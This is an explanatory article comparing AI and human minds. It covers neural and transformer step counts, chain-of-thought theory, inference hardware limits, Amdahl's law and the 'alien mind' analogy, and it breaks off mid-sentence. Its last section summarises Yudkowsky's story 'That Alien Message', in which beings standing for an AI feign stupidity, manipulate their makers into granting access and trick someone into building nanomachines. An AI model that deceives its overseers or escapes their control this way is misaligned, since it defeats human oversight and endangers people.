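# Machine and human minds compared: thinking speed, access to information, and the idea of AI as an alien mind

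## What is being compared: speed, information and ways of thinking

People have compared computers with human minds since the first computers were built. They compare how fast each one thinks, how much information each can hold, look up and pass on, and whether the two reach their answers in similar ways. Today the comparison is mostly with large language models, which are programs trained on a huge body of human writing to continue text. These models now also write software, search the web and carry out long tasks. Some writers call them "alien minds", while others stress how much of the human record they were trained on.

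### Neurons and language models

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a short electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, along its output fibre. The pulse acts on the next cells through junctions called synapses. It is all or nothing, and the cell needs a moment to recover afterwards. Sejnowski (1987), in a book chapter on computation in the cortex, wrote that a spike lasts about a millisecond and that almost everything a neuron sends further than a millimetre travels as spikes. The brain has around 86 billion neurons, each linked to thousands of others, and the teaching notes of the Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science group, put their firing rate at roughly 100 times a second.

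Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, estimated that a neuron firing at that rate conveys only about five bits to its neighbour, enough for one letter of the alphabet. He also judged the evidence good enough to assume that long-term memory consists of changes in the strength of connections between neurons, since new fibres grow too slowly in adults to explain learning. The same tissue therefore stores memories and computes. Sejnowski contrasted the cortex in this respect with digital computers, where memory and processor are separate.

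A language model is also a network of simple units with adjustable connections, but the connections are numbers in a computer. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights hold what the model has learned and normally stay fixed after training. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer works on the output of the one below.

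A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it predicts the next token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 passes. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the question, any documents supplied with it and whatever the model has written so far. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

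A model can draw on its weights, its context window, and whatever its tools can fetch. A person has rough counterparts in long-term memory, the few things in mind at the moment, and the library.

Ways of thinking are harder to characterise than speed or storage. Some researchers look inside a model for representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for something and affect what the model does. Others study generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training, or its capability profile, the pattern of tasks at which it is strong or weak. Language models have also learned to produce personas, characters with their own traits and habits. This makes it easy to anthropomorphise the models, which means attributing human mental traits to them without sufficient grounds.

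### Two meanings of "fast"

Suppose a bakery needs three hours to make a loaf, because the dough has to be kneaded, left to rise and baked, in that order. If the owner hires nine more bakers and buys nine more ovens, the shop makes ten loaves every three hours instead of one, but a customer who wants a single loaf still waits three hours. Throughput, the work finished per unit of time, has increased tenfold, while latency, the delay between the start of an operation and its result, is unchanged.

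The extra ovens add parallelism, which means doing many steps at the same time. Quicker yeast and a hotter oven would increase serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. Improving one can worsen the other. A baker who waits until the oven is full bakes more bread in each firing, but whoever ordered first waits longer. Companies that run language models face the same tradeoff when they group many users' requests on one chip.

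How much parallelism helps depends on the task. A thousand readers can review a thousand contracts at once, but if each line of a proof depends on the line before, only greater serial speed will finish it sooner.

### The hundred-step argument

The best-known estimate of how serial human thinking is comes from the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who published it in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, gave the sum in a few lines. Show people a picture to name, or ask them whether a sound is an English noun, and they respond correctly in about half a second. A neuron's basic computing time is a few milliseconds. Take it as five:

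500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps.

The chain of neural events between seeing a picture and naming it can't be much longer than about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. The brain must therefore do a great deal at each step. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear with either of two corners nearest the viewer. When the viewer's perception switches between the two, every judgement about which corner lies in front of which changes together, in less than a second.

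Parallelism is also limited by the number of parts. About a million fibres leave each eye. A brain that gave one neuron to every possible line between two points on the retina would need a million times a million neurons, or 10<sup>12</sup>. Feldman's figure for the whole brain was about 10<sup>11</sup>, which is too few for this brute-force approach.

The number of steps the brain can take in half a second is a rough estimate. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire. At 20 milliseconds per step, only 25 successive steps fit into half a second. The philosopher Ron Mallon, in his lecture notes, assumed 100 to 1,000 changes of state a second, which gives 50 to 500 steps in the same time. Mallon also pointed out that a step has no fixed size. For example, pressing "print" is one step for the person at the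 keyboard but a great many for the machine.

Feldman's circle took the argument as support for connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, over the older view that thought is the manipulation of symbols by rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn's larger complaint was that absolute speed depends on how a process is built and reveals nothing about what kind of process it is. Symbolic systems can also run in parallel. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that nobody knew whether the firing of neurons was even the right event to count, since some chemical processes in a cell's branches are slower and others faster, and concluded that the constraint "excludes nothing".

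This is a good reply to the connectionists, but it matters much less when comparing speeds, because that comparison is about how a system is built. It is still unclear what to count as a step, and this is true of machines as well.

The argument also covers only quick acts of recognition. Someone who works on a problem for ten minutes has time for about 120,000 five-millisecond steps. People build long chains of reasoning by carrying earlier results forward, in memory or on paper.

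### The same sum for a language model

In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, one forward pass goes through 100 layers in sequence, about as many steps as the brain takes in half a second. In both cases, many operations run in parallel at each step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calls the serial work a model can do without writing anything out *opaque serial depth*. This measure is based on circuit depth, which treats a computation as a network of simple logic gates. The depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and it gives the minimum number of steps that must happen in order, however many gates work in parallel.

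Writing lets a model do more computation in sequence. If a 100-layer model produces 5,000 tokens one after another, it runs through 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 layers in sequence. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the general form, in which *m* tokens written in turn by a model of *L* layers give on the order of *m* × *L* sequential operations. Feeding in the same number of extra tokens all at once would add parallel work but no serial work. By this count, a 100-layer model needs about ten additional tokens for a task with 1,000 sequential steps. This is an idealised minimum because it assumes that every layer does useful work and that each token can carry the intermediate result.

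Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With *T* steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. In experiments on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeated squaring and working out the combined effect of a long series of reshufflings, accuracy rose sharply when the models could write out their steps, especially in models with few layers.

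How much reasoning a transformer must write out before answering depends on the kind of problem. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a chain of thought that grows with the logarithm of the input's length brings modest gains, while one that grows in proportion to the input is enough to handle all regular languages. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in a single reading.

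Length alone does not help, though. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that when filler tokens or a restatement of the question replace the reasoning, accuracy drops to the ceiling for a single pass, or to chance on a maximally serial task. The tokens have to build on one another, and once the chain is complete, a shallow computation can read the answer from it.

Most of these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not settle whether a particular large model can do a given short sum without writing out the steps. They do explain why a system with enormous parallel capacity gains from writing things down, and in this it resembles a person with a pencil more closely than one might have expected. The step counts cannot show whether a model or a brain is faster, because a layer does a different amount of work from a neuron's firing. Electronic parts switch about a million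 times faster than neural ones, but the counts do not measure how long each step takes.

### Faster, more numerous, better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass human minds, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

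*Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, follows Bostrom in defining a collective superintelligence as a system that, as a whole, vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A thousand copies of a chatbot answering a thousand customers have high throughput but can still fall far short of this. The companion entry by Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*, sets a minimum speed of only that of a typical human mind, so the rest of the system's advantage has to come from thinking better.

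Speed therefore doesn't guarantee quality. Someone who knows no Hungarian won't understand a Hungarian page by reading it a thousand times faster. But speed can improve quality by allowing more work in the same time, and with enough time the same person could learn Hungarian. Language models show a modest form of this. Longer chains of thought often go with better results on hard problems, so a model that writes faster can fit more reasoning into a minute and may give a better answer. Whether it does depends on whether more steps of the kind the model can take would help solve the problem.

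### Kinds of evidence

Claims about speed, information and ways of thinking rest on very different kinds of evidence. Calculations from the known properties of neurons and chips can set limits on what is possible, but those limits depend on assumptions about what counts as a step. Analogies, including the one with an alien mind, can help researchers decide what to look for but cannot confirm that it is there. Measurements can establish how fast a particular system or group of people did a particular task, and how much they retained. A laboratory experiment that changes one condition and holds the others constant can show that the condition makes a difference, at least for the systems and tasks tested. Observation of working systems can prove that a behaviour occurs in real use, but it seldom isolates the cause.

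## Calculations: how much faster could a machine think?

Arguments that machines could think much faster than people usually start from how quickly their parts switch. Bostrom made the comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor goes through about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz):

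2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000.

Signals also travel faster in machines. A nerve fibre carries a pulse at 120 metres a second or less, while an optical link carries one at close to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is about 2.5 million times as fast. Signal speed limits how large a mind can be. Suppose any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve pulse covers at most 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the brain can't be more than 60 centimetres across. Bostrom calculated that an electronic system meeting the same condition could be the size of a dwarf planet.

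Like Feldman and Ballard, Bostrom reasoned that neurons are so slow that the brain can perform perhaps a hundred operations in sequence each second, so it has to rely on parallelism. Many important algorithms are hard to run in parallel. He argued that a machine that could recognise patterns as the brain does, and also work quickly through long sequences of steps, would handle tasks that need such algorithms far more efficiently. He did not conclude that a machine would think ten million times faster.

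### A thousand operations for every spike

To get from the speed of the parts to the speed of a mind, one has to assume how many machine steps replace one neural step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They allowed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, for each spike. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, so it could get through a million spikes' worth of work in that time. A fast neuron fires 100 times a second:

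1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

The book's companion site explains the assumption in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. In the simplest model of the brain, each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuitry determines which neurons fire next. A device built this way would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought it too crude to do a brain's work, and with fixed rules it could not learn. They instead imagined that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of a single spike and change state 1,000 times in a row, as if the spike met 999 other influences along its path, each affecting the next. They considered this a generous allowance for the brain's complexity.

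Yudkowsky and Soares offered the result as a statement about what is physically possible with existing transistors, not as an estimate of how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry. The result also covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They wrote that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but that they themselves would be surprised if its longest unavoidable chain of steps were well over a thousand, because biological computation tends to be parallel.

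The answer depends heavily on that guess. If replacing a spike took 100,000 steps in series, the machine would be only 100 times faster, and at 10 million steps the advantage would disappear. The calculation also assumes separate circuitry for every neuron, all working at once. At hundreds of transistors per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need tens of trillions of transistors, more than any one chip holds, even without counting the synapses. Above all, someone would have to know what the circuits should compute. The calculation is a convincing argument that biology has not reached the limit of speed, but it can't give the speed of any machine that people know how to build.

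### Fifty tokens a second

The researcher Ege Erdil objected to this way of reasoning in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He criticized the use of the ratio between the clock speed of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and the firing rate of neurons.

A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but useful operations take many ticks. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest store of fast memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a large table of weights with the numbers that represent the text. Because of these and other delays, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100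 microseconds.

Erdil then took a typical large model with about 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer that must follow one another:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token,

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second.

The chip can work on many people's requests during those 20 milliseconds, but it can't speed up any one response, because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. Fifty tokens a second is not far from human reading speed, so Erdil saw no meaningful sense in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He recommended comparing throughput instead. In the discussion below the post, he softened his position, saying that AIs can think faster than humans, but not ten million times faster.

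Erdil's calculation is a good correction to the clock-speed ratio, but 50 is not a physical limit, and services on sale in 2026 exceed it. The 100-microsecond figure reflects an economic choice to use each chip efficiently. An operator willing to use chips less efficiently can split each multiplication among many of them, so that each chip processes only a small block.

Steinhardt (2022) had already worked through this option in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. He estimated that a cluster of A100s takes 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication, so a model with 160 multiplications in sequence would finish a forward pass in about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes around 250 milliseconds to read a word. Reaching this speed requires between 512 and 2,048 GPUs for the models he considered. He also found that halving the chips' utilization makes the pass four times faster, until communication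 delays limit the speed. Comparing a forward pass with reading a word is rough, since the two may involve very different amounts of understanding, but the example shows how much Erdil's figure depends on cost.

#### Building the model into the chip

One commenter on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, proposed giving every weight its own multiplier. By the commenter's count, Nvidia's H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. At the H100's clock speed, each layer would take about a millionth of the time a brain needs for a comparable step, assuming the brain takes one or two thousand steps a second.

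Another participant replied that the speed of light would limit how fast such a machine could run. The participant estimated that a chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs over three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the commenter's rate for the brain, far less than a million times.

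The engineer answered that nobody would build it with one clock. Thousands of chips could each run on their own clock and pass results along optical links, with each cluster computing one layer. This keeps the local clocks fast, but a token still has to pass through every layer in order, and the distance between clusters adds latency. Nobody in the exchange calculated how much, which depends on how tightly engineers can pack the hardware. The engineer also doubted that anyone would want such a machine, because slower systems shared among many users earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

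Energy use also suggests that machines could think faster. A third commenter estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, which is 100,000 times less. Chips can use extra power to run faster, so an algorithm like the brain's might run much faster in silicon if anyone knew how to write it. Erdil estimated that a brain does about as much computing on 20 watts as an H100 does on 700. That would make the chip less energy-efficient, but it could still be faster.

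#### Smaller models, and faster at what?

A model with fewer layers has lower latency because it has fewer steps to run in sequence. Gwern (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, lists this among several ways to make models respond faster. Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, merge several thin layers into a wide one, build fixed weights directly into a chip, or run the hardware at a higher clock speed with stronger cooling. Gwern started from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the same task took about 10 milliseconds with all the improvements combined, though nobody has built such a system.

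Erdil emphasized that smaller models tend to give worse answers. A calculator multiplies far faster than GPT-4 writes, but few people would conclude that it thinks faster. As an example of the opposite case, he cited chess in 1997, when programs on home computers needed far more time than the best players to match them. Others in the discussion disputed the details, because strong human players also improve with more time and might have improved faster than the programs. Still, the example shows that a claim about speed needs a fixed standard of quality, since a system can otherwise always become "faster" by doing a worse job.

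### Memory and wiring

Processors do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers to do it with. To produce a token, a chip has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. The largest models often use only some of their weights each time, and engineers call these the active weights. For a single stream of text on a single chip this gives a simple limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

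Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can read from memory in a second. If a model has 32 billion active weights, each stored in one byte, the chip must read 32 gigabytes to produce each token. At 8 terabytes a second, that takes 32 ÷ 8,000 = 0.004 seconds, so the chip can produce at most 250 tokens a second, however quickly it multiplies.

In Steinhardt's example, an A100 needs about 330 microseconds to read half a gigabyte of weights but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic on one input, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip handles 256 inputs at once, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400. Throughput rises about two hundredfold, while each input takes only about a fifth longer. Companies therefore run many users' requests on the same chip, which lets them sell a lot of machine output cheaply without making any one stream much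 faster.

Several chips can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time. Ten chips would give ten times the speed if they never had to talk to one another. In practice they have to combine their partial results after each matrix multiplication, about four times per layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, wrote the resulting time per token as

time = *L* × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*N* × *B*),

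where *L* is the number of layers, *N* the number of chips, *W* the size of the weights in bytes and *B* the memory bandwidth of one chip. The first term is time spent communicating, and it grows with the number of chips. The second is time spent reading memory, and it shrinks.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, and an H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second. If a single chip had room for the model, it would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. With 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication between chips takes 2.6, which gives about 234 tokens a second. Beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the model because communication time rises by more than reading time falls. With 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 milliseconds but communication takes 5.8, so the speed drops to about 160 tokens a second.

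By this formula, the fastest possible speed on H100s ranges from 966 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights to 56 for GPT-4, based on an unofficial account of its design. Very roughly, speed falls with the square root of a model's size. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them does, because every extra layer adds rounds of communication. Erdil concluded that communication delays limit large systems more than memory bandwidth does. Steinhardt had allowed about 1.5 microseconds of delay for each multiplication. In Erdil's formula, the delay grows with the number of chips and reaches about 8 microseconds with 26 of them, so Steinhardt's 0.7 milliseconds looks optimistic by that formula.

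Better hardware has raised these limits only slowly. In a more detailed version of the model, Llama 3 70B could reach at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each new generation increased speed by around 25%.

With *speculative decoding*, the large model doesn't need a separate pass for every token, as assumed above. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because it already has the drafted tokens as input. If the large model gives a drafted token probability *p* and the small model gave it *q*, the program accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token in a way that keeps the overall output statistically identical to the large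 model's own.

If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance and the draft is γ tokens long, one round yields on average (1 − α<sup>γ</sup>) ÷ (1 − α) tokens. With α = 0.8 and a draft of five tokens, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens. Erdil estimated that the method doubles the output of Llama 3.1 405B at a fixed cost per token. It works because much of what a large model writes is easy to predict, so it helps least where the text is hard to predict.

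All these figures are for particular chips. Some companies, such as Groq, avoid the delay of fetching weights from separate memory by storing them on the processing chips, and Erdil left their hardware out of his comparison. His limits are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what transistors could do in principle, but they show that a model running on present-day GPUs reaches only a small fraction of that speed.

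### How much computing the brain does

Serial speed is useful only if there is enough hardware to do all the parallel work at each step. How much hardware a machine would need to match a brain depends on how much the brain computes, and estimates of that vary a thousandfold.

The highest estimate comes from counting signals. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He treated this as close to an upper limit because the brain seems highly redundant and large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He acknowledged that the exact timing of signals might also matter, which could raise the estimate tenfold, but thought his other inputs were too high.

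The robotics researcher Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges in images, as his robots' vision programs also did. He compared the two to estimate how much computing one retinal neuron does, then multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain. The result was 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 1,000 per neuron. The weak point is the extrapolation from the retina to the rest of the brain. Bostrom saw no reason for the retina to be more redundant than the cortex. He expected the cortex to be more redundant, in which case Moravec's figure would be too high. But neurons that help detect edges may still be a poor guide to neurons that do other work, such as planning.

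In his reply on clock speeds, Erdil used 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is between the two. A forward pass of the large models of the time took 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so a brain's worth of computing could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. People produce words much more slowly, so if the estimate is right, the brain does far more computing for each word than those models did.

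A machine's possible speed advantage over a person depends on how much computation the brain does. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second could run a program that thinks exactly as the brain does at most 10,000 times faster than a person if the brain does 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and at most ten times faster if it does 10<sup>17</sup>. Communication between the parts of the computer would lower both figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates communication within the brain separately, using a benchmark of how fast a computer moves information internally. It puts the brain at 18 to 640 trillion "traversed edges" a second, up to ten times as much as the supercomputers of the day.

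Another problem with all these estimates is that a chip's operations per second are available to its user, while a brain's are a guess about what happens inside it. A commenter on Erdil's post argued that a process that needs less computation might produce the same thoughts, much as a pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the activity in a pupil's head. The estimates therefore apply most directly to a machine that closely copies the brain. A machine built differently might need much less computing for the same work, or much more.

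### Problems that must go step by step

More chips help with work that can run in parallel. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied how much of a transformer's work can be done this way, and their theorems explain why its serial speed matters so much.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied transformers that must answer immediately after reading their input. They proved that a circuit of simple gates can do anything such a transformer can, as long as the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the total with a fixed number. The circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, but the number of layers stays the same. The problems these circuits can solve make up a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. They are the problems that enough processors working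 in parallel could solve in a constant amount of time.

Solving large systems of linear equations almost certainly lies outside this class, and so does deciding whether a route exists between two points in a city of one-way streets. Both results rest on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. On any problem outside this class, a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers at once will fail on some sufficiently long inputs, though the theorem doesn't specify how long.

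Merrill and Sabharwal suggested a general explanation called the *parallelism tradeoff*. Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because transformers process all the words of a passage at the same time. This is possible only if the computation has no long chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. They argued that any design that is as easy to run in parallel would probably have similar limits, though they presented this as speculation. They also considered that the restriction might help models learn by narrowing down what they can learn.

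A chain of thought restores the missing steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved this using a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on long tapes. A transformer can imitate *t* steps of such a machine by writing *t* tokens, each recording what changed. A number of tokens proportional to the square of the input's length is enough for the one-way streets problem. If the chain may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem on which very short chains, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, helped.

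The proofs of what transformers can do assume a slightly idealised design. They also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

When a problem has to be solved step by step, the token rate determines how long the solution takes. If it needs a chain of 10,000 tokens, a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 200 seconds, and one that writes 250 takes 40. Having a thousand copies each try a different approach and keeping the best result may well produce a better answer, but each attempt still has to run from beginning to end.

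### Amdahl's law

A machine with an extremely high token rate may still finish a job only slightly sooner, because most jobs include steps other than thinking. The overall speedup can be calculated with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

Say that a job takes one unit of time, that a share *p* of it can go faster, and that this part now runs *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the whole job runs faster by a factor of

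S = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking makes up 90% of a job and only the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its original time, which makes it about 9.9 times faster. However large the thinking speedup *s* becomes, the overall speedup S never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p*, the share of the job spent thinking, is 0.9.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
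|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The table shows how many times faster the whole job gets. In most rows, raising the thinking speedup from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes almost no difference. The neuron-and-transistor argument is about whether a machine thinks a thousand or a million times faster than a person, but in practice that matters only for work that is almost entirely thought.

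Some work could speed up about as much as the thinking behind it. A mathematician looking for a proof may need only time and paper. Programming comes close, since the tests also run on a computer. Running a company would speed up only in part. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post expected that an AI founder would someday read up on tax law, write job advertisements and compare offices 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where it had to wait for other people.

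Much of the waiting in farming, medicine and engineering is for physical processes. Concrete has to cure and castings have to cool. Cells take hours or weeks to grow into complex structures. A trial to find out whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes like these will soon hold it back.

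The engineer who proposed the dedicated chip illustrated this with the design of a new engine. Suppose an AI can do ten years of design work in a day and produce 1,000 candidates. Factories then take a month to build all 1,000 in parallel, and accelerated tests that reproduce years of wear in a few weeks take another month. Ten such rounds take about 20 months, while human designers would need 100 years. The project finishes about 60 times sooner, although the thinking is more than 3,000 times faster. Even instant thinking would barely shorten the project, because each round would still need two months of building and testing. A new AI chip would be even harder to speed up, because each round would require months on the production line.

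A sixtyfold speedup is still large, and people who expect rapid change can accept the bottleneck. One of them replied that he defined an "intelligence explosion" as AI research going at least ten times faster than now. By Amdahl's law, that requires thinking to make up more than 90% of the work. He estimated that the slowest parts of AI research would still allow a tenfold speedup.

The share *p* is not fixed, either. The law applies to a job whose organisation stays the same, but a fast thinker might reorganise the work to wait less. It could replace some experiments with simulations, choose the remaining ones more carefully, or build things from parts that are quick to test. One participant suggested starting with biology, where some materials multiply quickly. The total mass of a fruit fly population, for example, can double every two days. The engineer was sceptical about simulation.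 Published papers often describe methods vaguely and leave out failed experiments, so a simulation based on them would be unreliable in exactly the areas nobody has studied. Its designers would have to correct it with new experiments, which would still be limited by how fast cells grow and metal cools.

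## The alien mind as an argument

Calculations about chips can't show what kind of thinking a fast machine would do. Many writers have answered that question by comparing an advanced AI to a mind from another planet. An argument from analogy starts with two things that share some features and concludes that they share another. Researchers expect a drug that helps mice to have some effect on people because mice and people have similar organs, and they can look up how often such predictions have been right. Nobody has met an alien, so there is no record of how often alien minds turn out to be hostile, clever or impossible to understand. The analogy therefore can't make it more probable that an AI would have any of these traits, but it can help us notice when a belief about minds in general is really only a belief about people.

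### From *Solaris* to *An Alien Mind*

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists study an intelligent ocean on a distant planet. It produces vast structures and eventually human-like visitors. The scientists can describe and classify these, but they never learn what they mean to the ocean. The philosopher Aaron Sloman made a related academic argument in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He proposed mapping a space of possible minds, with people, other animals and machines in different parts of it, and rejected the search for a single line between things with minds and things without.

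Yudkowsky used this to warn about prediction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because all human brains have nearly the same design. They do the same with other kinds of mind, often without noticing. His example was the old magazine cover of a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

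In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kevin Kelly suggested thinking of AIs as artificial aliens, valuable because they would think about problems in ways people don't. The historian Yuval Noah Harari proposed in *Nexus* (2024) that "AI" might as well stand for "alien intelligence", since it makes decisions and generates ideas in ways foreign to people. Around the end of 2022, people began sharing a drawing online of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the language model, and the mask represents the polite assistant that users meet.

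In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay titled *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that its capability becomes harder to judge as it overtakes people in more respects. He expected AI systems to play a growing part in their own development, and called for slower progress until the industry has shared safety standards.

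These writers used the word "alien" for different things. Lem was writing about the limits of understanding, Yudkowsky about motives, and Kelly about useful variety. A reader can accept any one of their arguments without accepting the others.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, combines the alien analogy with the argument about speed. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one star each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The one-second spacing is seen only from Earth. Some stars brighten and others dim, so Earth is receiving a binary code at one bit a second.

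The bits fall into groups of 32. After 512 groups the pattern roughly repeats, as one row of a picture resembles the next, and after 256 rows the stars stop flickering:

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

This is half a megabyte and takes about a month and a half to arrive. In the ten years before the next picture, the world's best scientists narrow the possibilities to two theories. The picture could be a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it could be a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, the scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

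The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the leading automaton theories, because the picture makes sense as small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. The third contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expected.

Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright and have badly underestimated their audience. By now people are also fairly sure that they live in a simulation on the senders' computer.

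A million years after that, the senders explain how to signal back. Most of humanity is in frozen sleep, and a crew of nine geniuses keeps watch. The humans pretend to be stupid while they study the senders' psychology, and they persuade the senders to give them access to the senders' internet. They read a few of the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders had. They solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding in about a century, then trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post. The mixture builds tiny machines, which let humanity act in the senders' world. Half a billion years have passed on Earth since the senders began to speak, but only three days have passed for the senders.

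The humans in the story stand for the AI, and the slow senders for its makers. If the senders' days are as long as Earth's, the humans think

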